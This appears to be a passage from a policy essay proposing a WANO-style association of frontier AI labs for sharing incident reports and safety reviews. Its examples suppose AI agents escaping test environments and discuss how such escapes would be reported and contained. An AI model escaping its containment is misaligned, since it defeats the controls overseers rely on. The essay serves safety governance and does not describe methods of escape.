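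Finally, nuclear plants are easy to find and count, and they can't be moved. Large data centres are easy to find too, but an inspector inside one can't see what the chips are training, and a lab can copy a finished model to another building in hours. An association could ask members to declare their large training runs, but it would have trouble finding any they left out.

AI has one advantage over nuclear power, which is that fewer organisations would have to join. About 150 organisations operated nuclear plants in 1989, while perhaps 20 labs in the world train models near the frontier. The chief executives of those labs could meet in one room, as those of the American nuclear utilities did.

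A voluntary association looks feasible for the Paris lab. The lab would gain from larger labs' experience, and if it resembles Mistral, it has already signed commitments like these. The Hangzhou lab might join an association that only exchanged reports and advice, but it would probably refuse inspections by Americans, and American labs would refuse inspections by its staff.

### What an AI association could borrow from WANO

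Regional centres would make joining easier. The Hangzhou lab could deal with a centre in Shanghai, and the Paris lab with one in Europe. Each centre would review its own members using common methods. One or two reviewers from a neutral country, such as Singapore, could join each team. But a centre may go easy on its members or answer to its government. WANO's Moscow centre lost its Ukrainian members after it failed to condemn the invasion.

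Confidential incident reports would be the most useful thing to copy. Suppose an agent at the Paris lab escapes from a test environment. The lab would send the association a short report covering the following points:

1. what the agent was supposed to do and what it did;
2. which control failed;
3. how long staff took to notice;
4. what stopped it.

The association would remove the lab's name and send the report to every member. The Hangzhou lab could then check its own test environments for the same flaw within days. The Paris lab would not have to reveal its model or training methods. Members would also need a common scale for judging how serious an incident was. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that OpenAI has proposed shared measures for classifying incidents, both in testing and after release.

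A channel of this kind would complement the one between Washington and Beijing, which is meant for serious incidents. Near misses are more common than serious incidents, and labs learn more from them. The association should worry about any member that never reports a near miss, a lesson WANO learned from its "silent units".

An AI association could also help labs approaching the frontier for the first time. Before a new lab's first very large training run, a team could check its security, test environments and emergency plans. WANO does this for new nuclear operators without taking a position on whether they should build a reactor. An AI association would have more reason to hesitate, because each new lab adds to the race and creates another place where an accident can happen. It should help these labs contain a model but not build one.

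### Whether sharing safety knowledge spreads capability

The main objection to all this is that it could make rivals stronger, as safety research has done before. Training models on human feedback, a method safety researchers helped develop, made chatbots better behaved but also useful enough to sell. A lab that has held back a model for fear of an accident may also release it sooner once someone shows it how to prevent one.

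How much this matters depends on the kind of knowledge.

| What the association might share | Would it help a rival build a better model? | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent escaped a test, and what stopped it | hardly | all members |
| How thieves tried to steal a model's weights | hardly | all members, once the victim has fixed the flaw |
| General methods for testing dangerous abilities | a little | all members |
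| Exactly how a model could help an attacker | perhaps not, but it would help attackers | the lab and its government |
| Training methods that make models safer | often | members decide case by case |

The second row needs an exception for cases where the thief works for a member's government. A warning to every member would then also warn the thief, so the association's staff would need the freedom to delay the warning.

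Rival governments have shared safety knowledge under worse conditions. In the early 1960s American officials openly described the locks they were adding to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would add its own. These locks don't make a bomb more powerful, and advice on containing an AI agent doesn't make the agent more powerful either.

The United States would also gain little by keeping such advice secret. Chinese labs are catching up with each American advance within months, mostly without help from American safety teams. If the Hangzhou lab is going to have an agent that can break out of its test environment by next summer, Americans are better off if the lab's engineers already know how the last agent escaped.
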